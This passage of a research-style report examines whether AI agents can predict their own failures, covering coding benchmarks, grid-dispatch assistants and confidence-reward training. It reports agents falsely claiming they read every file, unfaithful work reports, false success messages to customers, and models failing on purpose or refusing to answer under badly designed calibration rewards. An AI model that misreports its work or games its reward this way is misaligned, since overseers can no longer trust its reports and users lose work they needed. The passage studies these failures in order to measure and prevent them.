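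The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will repeat the market's overreactions to news. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts.

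These results show that systems built on language models can produce good probabilities about events in the world. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can detect when its own reasoning has failed. A forecaster who always reports the base rate, like agent B, is perfectly calibrated without any self-knowledge. Forecasting questions often have a usable base rate, and Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo. But whether a dispatcher's switching plan works may depend on whether the assistant misread the request, which a news search can't reveal.

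Some of the bots' calibration also comes from outside the model. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result with a calibration step, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. These limits are sensible because the logarithmic score sets no maximum penalty for a forecast of 100 per cent that turns out wrong. The team score then uses the median forecast of ten bots on each yes-or-no question, which removes many individual mistakes.

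A grid operator could recalibrate an assistant's stated confidence in the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would lower most claims of 98 per cent to about 82 per cent, and the dispatcher would then have to check nearly everything, as with agent B.

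## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent that repairs a program may read dozens of files, edit several and run commands, and its confidence has to cover all of that work, not just one answer. An early mistake can ruin everything that follows, or the agent may notice it and recover. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably mark each step right or wrong, because many routes lead to a solution. Evaluators therefore score only the final outcome, so a run of 50 steps gives them one result.

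Agents also change direction during a task, and confidence in an approach that an agent later abandons is a poor guide to its final answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of the runs contained an explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60 halfway through, compared with 0.85 at the last step.

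The clearest evidence on such long tasks comes from coding, because automated tests show whether the program works. Researchers can hide the tests from the agent, ask it how likely it is to pass them, and get the result within minutes.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each one, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, and this agent could read files but not run code.

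Before the work began, this second agent saw only the problem and the existing program. At 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through, it also saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the program). A separate review of the same patch began with instructions to look for bugs.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
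|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The ordinary reviews were far too optimistic for all three models. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. A reviewer that ignored the patches and always reported the model's overall success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

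The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Those made before the work scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though the agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Claude's 95 per cent interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

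Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence in other agents too, and proposed a related cause, agents' tendency to justify an action once they have committed to it.

A second prediction from another company's model would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct.

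The estimates during the work fell towards the actual success rate. Confidence dropped on 97 per cent of Claude's tasks and 71 per cent of GPT's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". But it dropped on both successes and failures, and average confidence on the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures.

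A falling confidence line helped the pilots in the icing experiment because the aid was usually wrong when its confidence was low. For these coding agents, the line would have fallen on nearly every task, and an operator who stopped the work when it fell would have stopped good and bad runs at about the same rate. Prompting the agent to look for signs of confusion may be part of the reason, since unfinished work usually has some. Gemini may have been an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it solved only 22 tasks, so the evidence is weak.

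### A reviewer that looks for bugs

The bug-hunting review differed only in that the agent had to look for problems with the patch before estimating whether it was correct. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, but more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52.

One task concerned OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, whose search results were missing an identifier. The patch added one line to fetch the identifier. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched how the program handled other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function, which prepares the results for display, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25 per cent chance, and the patch failed.

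In that case the bug hunt found a real fault. To check whether this was typical, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the hunt lowered the success estimates for good and bad patches.

| Average reduction in the estimate | Good patches | Bad patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the instruction to look for bugs lowered the reviewer's estimates for good and bad patches alike. Lowering every estimate improves the calibration of any overconfident agent, and Platt scaling did this with less computation and far better calibration, reaching an ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on bad patches, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Recalibration cannot raise AUROC in this way. However, the difference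 between good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either model, so the instruction may help less than the OpenLibrary example suggests.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) shows how little recalibration can do without better discrimination between correct and incorrect code. Recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores on two other sets of programming tasks, but the recalibrated probabilities were hardly more useful than reporting the base rate every time.

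The reviewers' estimates were too high whether they judged their own model's patches or another's. Kaddour and colleagues compared the two on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91 per cent and its own 72. Both may have rated GPT's patches higher because those patches were better, as they were across the full 100 tasks.

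### Deciding whether to take the job

An agent that can predict, before starting a task, that it will fail could decline the task or hand it over. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before making its prediction. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

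They then made failure costly. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline, or accept and earn $1 for success and lose $1 for failure. It could solve half of the tasks on offer, and it saw the results of the jobs it had already accepted. If a is the share of solvable tasks it accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

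½ · (a − b)

A model that accepts every task breaks even. One that accepts 60 per cent of the tasks it can solve and 40 per cent of the tasks it cannot solve makes 10 cents per offer. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would make 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every job and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It had some of that ability from the start but could not benefit from it while accepting almost every job.

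Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions. But every model remained overconfident. Even after repeated failures, all of them predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier and easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro, and estimated their chance of success after every action. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on the others,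 so it separated the two better early on than later.

This is the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw with Claude Opus 4.5, where confidence fell during the task. The tasks, models and judges differed. The Sonnet models rated their own work in progress, while a separate agent with a more sceptical prompt judged Opus's. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend more on how someone asks about it than on how the task is going.

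### When no test can settle the answer

Many tasks have no hidden test. When an agent analyses a dataset and writes a report, often nobody knows the right conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether the agent would reach the same conclusion again.

GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 datasets to answer a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). It analysed each dataset 100 times, with small changes that should not matter, such as irrelevant extra columns. It also did 100 analyses of a version in which the experimenters had shuffled every column to remove any real relationship.

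A supervising agent then read the code and conclusion of each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. The supervisor hedged, with most of its estimates between 30 and 70. The correct figures should have spread across nearly the whole scale, because some answers in any group of repeats must rank near the top and others near the bottom. Its estimates were least informative on the shuffled data, where any firm "yes" was wrong.

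Human analysts who studied the same red-card data varied even more in their conclusions than the agent did. A stable conclusion can still be wrong, since an agent can make the same mistake 100 times. But running an analysis several times gives a much better idea of its stability than asking the agent does.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these and are much better at coding, but they still overestimate their work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4. The agents had 4 to 18 hours for each engineering task, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, and 100 is the estimated best result current technology allows.

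The agents worked with practice cases, but their final scores came from hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast its hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The smallest average error was 13 points, for Beam 1.0, and the largest was 40, for Gemini 4 Argon. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the score 80 per cent of the time. The score fell within the range in 55 per cent of runs and below it in 44 per cent.

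The agents' main error was underestimating how much worse they would do on the hidden cases than on the practice cases, not misjudging their practice results. They expected to do 5.5 points worse and actually did 18 points worse. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up the software that runs programs written in a version of Python. It found shortcuts for the individual practice programs and then measured its progress on those same programs.

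More checking did not fix this. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on two finished tasks and told some of them to test every change against the current version. Those agents left their work unchanged more often, but their hidden scores were no better. In about half of all runs, the agents named a risk that their work would fail on new cases, yet their forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

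The forecasts were of some use for ranking attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight captured 41 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, compared with 50 per cent for choosing the one with the highest score on the practice cases. The organisers had rejected tasks on which leading agents did well, which probably makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary engineering work.

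Agents can even be wrong about what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 53 per cent of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27 per cent it did not mention that it had missed any files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

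This is a different failure from a bad forecast. An agent can't be certain that a patch will pass hidden tests, but its own record shows which files it opened. A short script could compare that record with the list of files and print the ones it missed, so there is no good reason to rely on the agent's word. Other claims are harder to check automatically. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one false claim in 37 per cent of 435 reports. In one, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", although users had to press a button to load more.

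### From code to grids and vehicles

Nobody has repeated these experiments with AI assistants for grid dispatchers, but the two kinds of work are similar in some ways. Like a coding task, a switching plan is a series of steps with many acceptable versions, and the checks available beforehand cover only some of what could happen. A plan may keep every line within its limits today and fail when the next line trips, much as a patch can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

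Agents in control rooms probably won't be overconfident by the same amount. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that agents often fail, while much of the work in a control room is routine. An agent that always reports 73 per cent confidence is 38 points overconfident if it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, as GPT did, but 22 points underconfident if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

Poor discrimination is the more serious worry, because a high success rate does not fix it. Suppose an assistant proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 are faulty, and the dispatcher has time to check the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. The table shows how many faulty plans she would find if the confidence values for sound and faulty plans followed two bell curves of equal width.

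| AUROC | Similar to | Faulty plans found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Choosing at random | 10 |
| 0.58 | GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing its patches | 16 |
| 0.64 | Claude Opus 4.5 looking for bugs | 22 |
| 0.85 | Web-research agents at their last step | 56 |

The web-research agents did so much better that the type of task must matter, although the models also differed. One likely reason is that their answers were easier to check. If a question describes a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador, an agent can check a candidate against each clue. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.89 on one set of such questions and 0.79 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which usually offer fewer clues.

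Agents working on grids and vehicles have an advantage over coding agents because sensors show the result of an action within seconds. If an assistant opens a breaker and the current does not fall, it can tell at once that something is wrong. But a wrong switching action can overload another line immediately, whereas a patch does no harm until someone installs it. The dispatcher therefore needs a good estimate of the likelihood of success before the first action, and the coding agents' estimates at that stage were barely better than chance.

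An assistant can also use a solver to test a plan against the grid's physical limits, whereas the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied could not run anything. That should catch many faults, but a simulation only tests the conditions that someone has thought to include. The agents in *OWE-Bench* could run tests for hours and still overestimated their work.

Three tasks in *OWE-Bench* show how much those conditions matter. When agents wrote a procedure for designing concrete buildings, the hidden buildings resembled the practice ones, and agents scored only 3 points lower on the hidden set. Scores fell by 67 points when agents had to detect worn bearings in machines unlike those in their data, and by 70 points when they had to fill in cloud-covered parts of satellite images from new regions. On the last two tasks, agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. A control-room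 assistant might similarly predict quite well how its everyday plans will perform, but badly overestimate a plan it makes during an unusual storm.

Routine work also builds a record. As long as conditions stay the same, a long run of successes with one type of switching plan is better evidence than any confidence estimate the assistant could give.

Agents can fail at easy tasks without anyone noticing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success when the system's records showed otherwise, for example by telling a customer that a return request was in the system when it was not. These false reports were more common on easier tasks, because agents declared those tasks finished after little work. On a set of tasks involving everyday apps, false reports made up 76 per cent of failures among the agents that explicitly announced completion. A grid assistant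 can avoid this error by reading a breaker's position from its sensor before telling the dispatcher that the breaker is open.

The results apply least to robotaxis and to the air traffic agents Hawk and Falcon, which do not write out their confidence as a language model does. For language-model assistants on the grid, a direct test would be fairly easy to run. A simulator like the one in RTE's competitions can show whether a plan worked, just as hidden tests do for code. Researchers could ask the assistant for a probability before each plan, simulate the plan under failures and weather the assistant had not seen, and score the probabilities separately for routine and unusual weeks.

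## Training agents to predict their own failures

Recalibration can correct an agent's average confidence, but it can't help the agent tell its good work from its bad work. Training might do both, because it changes the model itself. The idea is to turn a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, into a reward. The agent states a probability c that it will succeed, software observes the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), and the agent receives

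reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of success.

| Stated probability | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **60%** | **0.84** | **0.64** | **0.76** |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The agent can learn to say "60" without knowing in advance that its chance is 60 per cent, because reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earn more reward, and "60" earns the most over many similar cases. The table also shows that rewards differ little near the best answer. Saying "70" instead of "60" lowers the average reward by only 0.01, so training needs many attempts to settle on the right number.

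### Rewards for single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this reward with the usual one for correct answers. A model earned one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between its confidence and the outcome. If it has a chance p of being right and says so, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

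The experimenters trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is small by current standards. The questions required combining facts from two paragraphs, and the experimenters sometimes removed one or both. Training on correctness alone produced 63.0 per cent accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training with the combined reward produced 62.1 per cent accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

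MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports a cut in calibration error of "up to 90 percent", which matches the result on the questions the model trained on. On six other sets of questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21 after this training, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either. The model still gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

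One obstacle is that a model is rewarded only for the confidence values it tries. If it nearly always reports 90 to 100, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, it rarely learns that 40 would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, even after confidence training, one model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder set of mathematics questions, but its confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. The paper proposes showing the model examples from the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins.

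### Confidence at every step

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP extended this kind of reward to long tasks by scoring the agent's confidence at every step against the attempt's final outcome. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that a sum of proper scores computed this way, with fixed positive weights, is itself strictly proper, which means the agent gets the best expected total only if it reports its true chance of eventual success at each step.

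Hathidara used a 7-billion-parameter model in three text-based environments. The model did household tasks in ALFWorld, played text adventure games in TextWorld, and looked for products in WebShop, a simulated online store. At each step it wrote one action and then a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt would succeed.

In the first experiments, the model trained offline, on recordings of the untrained agent. The table shows how well confidence at individual steps separated successful attempts from failures in new recordings.

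| AUROC | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, but in two of the three environments a formula using only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent. Successful attempts end earlier than failures, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. The last column removes this effect, and its figures are still clearly above chance, so the agent had learned more than how to count steps. The WebShop figure is based on only about 20 successful steps.

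Six versions of the reward, including plain distance, |c − Y|, gave similar AUROC values on WebShop, between 0.82 and 0.88. This doesn't show that plain distance is safe to use, because plain distance encourages exaggerated estimates and AUROC doesn't measure exaggeration.

### Learning from its own attempts

The agent then trained online, learning from its own new attempts. In each of 120 rounds in ALFWorld, it attempted four tasks six times each. Four variants of the reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 20.1 per cent of its attempts before this training and 18.9 to 20.3 per cent afterwards, so training its confidence did not noticeably harm its performance.

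Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning the base rate of success, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only about 5 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failures contain many more steps, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. The Brier scores also fell, from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that gave the base rate at every step would have scored in the same range.

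The first three steps are a better test because no attempt has run long yet. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10 per cent of those steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. A control version, rewarded for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, showed no clear gain.

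### Foresight, difficulty and elapsed steps

An agent's failure predictions can have a good AUROC because they reflect how hard the task is, how little time is left, or signs that this particular attempt is going wrong. Hathidara separated these explanations by restricting which steps the AUROC compares.

| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, first three steps | Difficulty, foresight | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
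| Different tasks, using each task's average confidence, first three steps | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Foresight | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | Foresight | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

For example, suppose the agent tries six times to put a clean mug on a shelf and succeeds twice. Comparing those six attempts with each other removes the effect of task difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of elapsed time. The agent will then score above 0.5 only if it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

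Training did not detectably improve this ability in ALFWorld. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the comparison within the same task as the main criterion, and none of the four variants met it. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

After training, the agent did recognise difficult tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent had given a confidence of exactly 50 per cent at the first step every time. After training, its AUROC at the first step was 0.64 to 0.70. This improvement had limited practical value, because if an operator let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, about 35 or 36 per cent of those attempts would succeed with or without the training.

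In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 15 to 26 per cent, and comparisons within the same task did improve during the first three steps. That improvement disappeared over the full attempt, and a control experiment could not show whether the confidence reward had caused it. Live WebShop attempts succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, too rarely to judge.

Recognising hard tasks and recognising failing attempts help a dispatcher in different ways. An assistant that recognises hard tasks can hand them over before it starts. The pilots in the icing experiment benefited from a confidence line that fell when the current attempt was going wrong. Hathidara's results give only weak evidence that training can produce such a signal.

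### Search tools and code interpreters

Tools also affect confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL, compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model: one without tools, one instructed to use tools, and one trained to use them. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

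| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Two-step factual questions, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| 2024 mathematics competition, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| 2025 mathematics competition, code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Mixed mathematics, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program may crash, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat having searched as a reason to believe its answer. This is plausible, but the type of question changed along with the tool, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The benefit of code is also modest, since 87 per cent confidence in a wrong answer would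 still mislead an operator.

A control-room assistant that looks up operating procedures resembles the search agent, and one that calls a power-flow solver resembles the agent with a code interpreter. It would be sensible to check calibration separately for each kind of tool.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that when agents saw fabricated evidence about events that nobody could predict, their decisions shifted by 48 percentage points but their stated probability by only 3. Barkan and colleagues had found that models' decisions roughly followed their stated probabilities, so the link between the two evidently depends on the situation. Training that improves only the stated probability might not change when the agent decides to act.

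### When the reward encourages failure

An agent can look perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, which earns the maximum every time under a reward for calibration alone. Damani and colleagues' combined reward is meant to remove this incentive, because an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, while a deliberate failure earns nothing.

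But when Xuan and colleagues used that reward to train search agents, the accuracy of the smallest one fell by almost half. They compared the reward with a version that cut the confidence penalty to a third, and with a "margin-separated reward" that gives every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero, whatever the stated confidence. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter agent on general knowledge.

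| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Full confidence penalty | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| One third of the penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An evaluator who looked only at ECE and AUROC would rate the second agent the best by far, even though it had stopped answering many questions correctly.

In theory, the full penalty should not have done this, but the theory applies to an agent that has already learned to report its true chances. At the start of training, an overconfident agent can quickly gain reward by lowering its confidence. If it overshoots and reports zero every time, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, the same as a wrong one, so training no longer rewards it for being right. Hard questions earn little even when the agent reports its confidence accurately. With a 10 per cent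 chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.01 points under the full penalty and 0.07 under the reduced one.

The problem doesn't always appear. A larger agent became more accurate on general knowledge under the full penalty, but its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested directly whether a badly designed reward makes models fail on purpose. With calibration-only rewards, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets. They also tried doubling the confidence penalty in the combined reward, so that an honest attempt earns

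p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50 per cent, so the model gains by giving up on those questions. The table shows accuracy on factual questions, some with missing information.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Normal confidence penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Double confidence penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty did relatively more damage on harder questions. It did almost none on one mathematics dataset, but on another the model stopped attempting questions altogether, even easy ones, more than half of which it could have solved. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. An operator might welcome that answer as a handover if the agent would nearly always have been wrong, but not if it could usually have done the job.

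Allowing a model to decline openly has a similar risk. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), models could decline to answer and lost points for errors. On one group of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering almost entirely within ten training steps and took about 6,000 more steps to recover. A model that never answers gets no reward for right answers, so it has little to learn from. Developers would therefore need to be careful if they trained models with the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for public tests.

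### Do the gains carry over?

Xuan and colleagues trained their search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on 1,000 factual questions from a different source. With the margin-separated reward, the ECE on these questions fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for the smallest agent, and from 0.44 to 0.15 and from 0.29 to 0.11 for two others. When they used live web search, the agents were still better calibrated than conventionally trained ones and had almost the same accuracy.

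They also trained a new agent with the reward on mathematics with a code interpreter. Because the agent was new, the result shows that the reward works in another field, not that an agent trained in one field stays calibrated in another. The ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on the easier questions, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 and from 0.69 to 0.52 on the two competitions, where the agent was weakest and remained badly overconfident.

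None of these tests involved a physical system. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Hathidara trained one agent of that size, and its AUROC improved by only 0.03, which could be chance. Much larger models may learn to predict their own failures more accurately, or they may find more ways to exploit a faulty reward.

### Choosing safer tasks

An agent with some choice of tasks could also improve its score by avoiding uncertain ones. Suppose a grid assistant can work on a routine plan, which has a 90 per cent chance of success and earns one point if it succeeds, or a harder plan, which has a 50 per cent chance and earns two. If only success is rewarded, the assistant averages 0.9 points on the routine plan and 1.0 on the harder one, so it chooses the harder one. The confidence penalty, p(1 − p), takes 0.09 points from the first average and 0.25 from the second. The assistant now averages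 0.81 points on the routine plan and 0.75 on the harder one, so it chooses the routine plan.

None of the training experiments above tested this, because the experimenters assigned every task. The agent in Hathidara's study chose its own actions, and each reward reinforced both the action and the confidence figure, so the agent could have learned to fail more predictably. Its success rate stayed steady, so there is no sign that it did. A dedicated test would let agents choose between tasks and compare their choices with and without the confidence reward.

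The difficulty comes from assuming that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their predictions affect it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that for yes-or-no questions, suitable rules can bring the forecaster's best report as close to an honest one as desired, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. An agent that carries out the task has far more influence over the outcome than a forecaster who only publishes a number.

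One possible safeguard is to reward the report separately from the work. In the version described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model gives its main answer, then writes a second text about what it did. The second text is rewarded only for honesty, and the model isn't penalized for admitting misconduct. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* adds that the report, tested with GPT-5 Thinking, also covers what the model was uncertain about. An agent's estimate of its chance of success could be rewarded separately in the same way. For full protection, that reward would have to change how the agent reports without affecting its choice of actions.

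### Too few disasters to learn from

The agents in these experiments had many failures to learn from. Hathidara's online training in ALFWorld used 2,880 attempts, and at the agent's usual success rate, about four in five would have failed. A grid assistant that fails once in 1,000 plans would fail about three times in the same number of attempts.

The squared penalty is also very small for errors in stated confidence near 100 per cent. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time but states 99.9 loses an average of only (0.999 − 0.99)², or 0.00008 points per attempt. Under the logarithmic score it would lose about 0.014, some 170 times as much. But because the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit, adding it to a reward for correctness can make deliberate failure worthwhile. Tan and colleagues calculate that, at full weight, a model gains by failing on purpose whenever its chance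 of success is below 65 per cent.

They also offer a compromise, in which a right answer given with confidence c earns c points and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). This is almost as strict as the logarithmic score near certainty, but a better chance of success always earns more. Accuracy stayed close to normal on three of the four datasets and fell on the fourth, from 53 to 33 per cent on its easier questions. None of these studies tested the compromise on failures as rare as one in 1,000.

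A simulator can produce more failures for training, for example by adding an opponent that cuts power lines, as in RTE's competitions. The agent's probabilities would then match the simulator's failure rate, so they would need correcting before use. If half of the training attempts fail but only one in 1,000 fails in service, a predicted 90 per cent chance of failure means a real chance of about 0.9 per cent, assuming that failures in the simulator otherwise look like those in service.

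Records from real operations are also incomplete, because if a dispatcher takes over whenever the assistant reports low confidence, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Raghu and colleagues extend their scoring method to unfinished attempts, but the extension assumes that those attempts ended for a reason unrelated to the agent's chance of success, such as a fixed step limit. A handover prompted by low confidence violates that assumption. A grid operator could fill part of the gap by letting the assistant finish its plan in a simulator after the dispatcher takes control of the real grid.

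## Reading confidence from inside the model

Engineers can also estimate an agent's chance of success without asking it for a number. They train a probe, a small classifier that computes the probability from the numbers inside the network while the agent works. This computed uncertainty requires no change to the language model.

### How to build a probe

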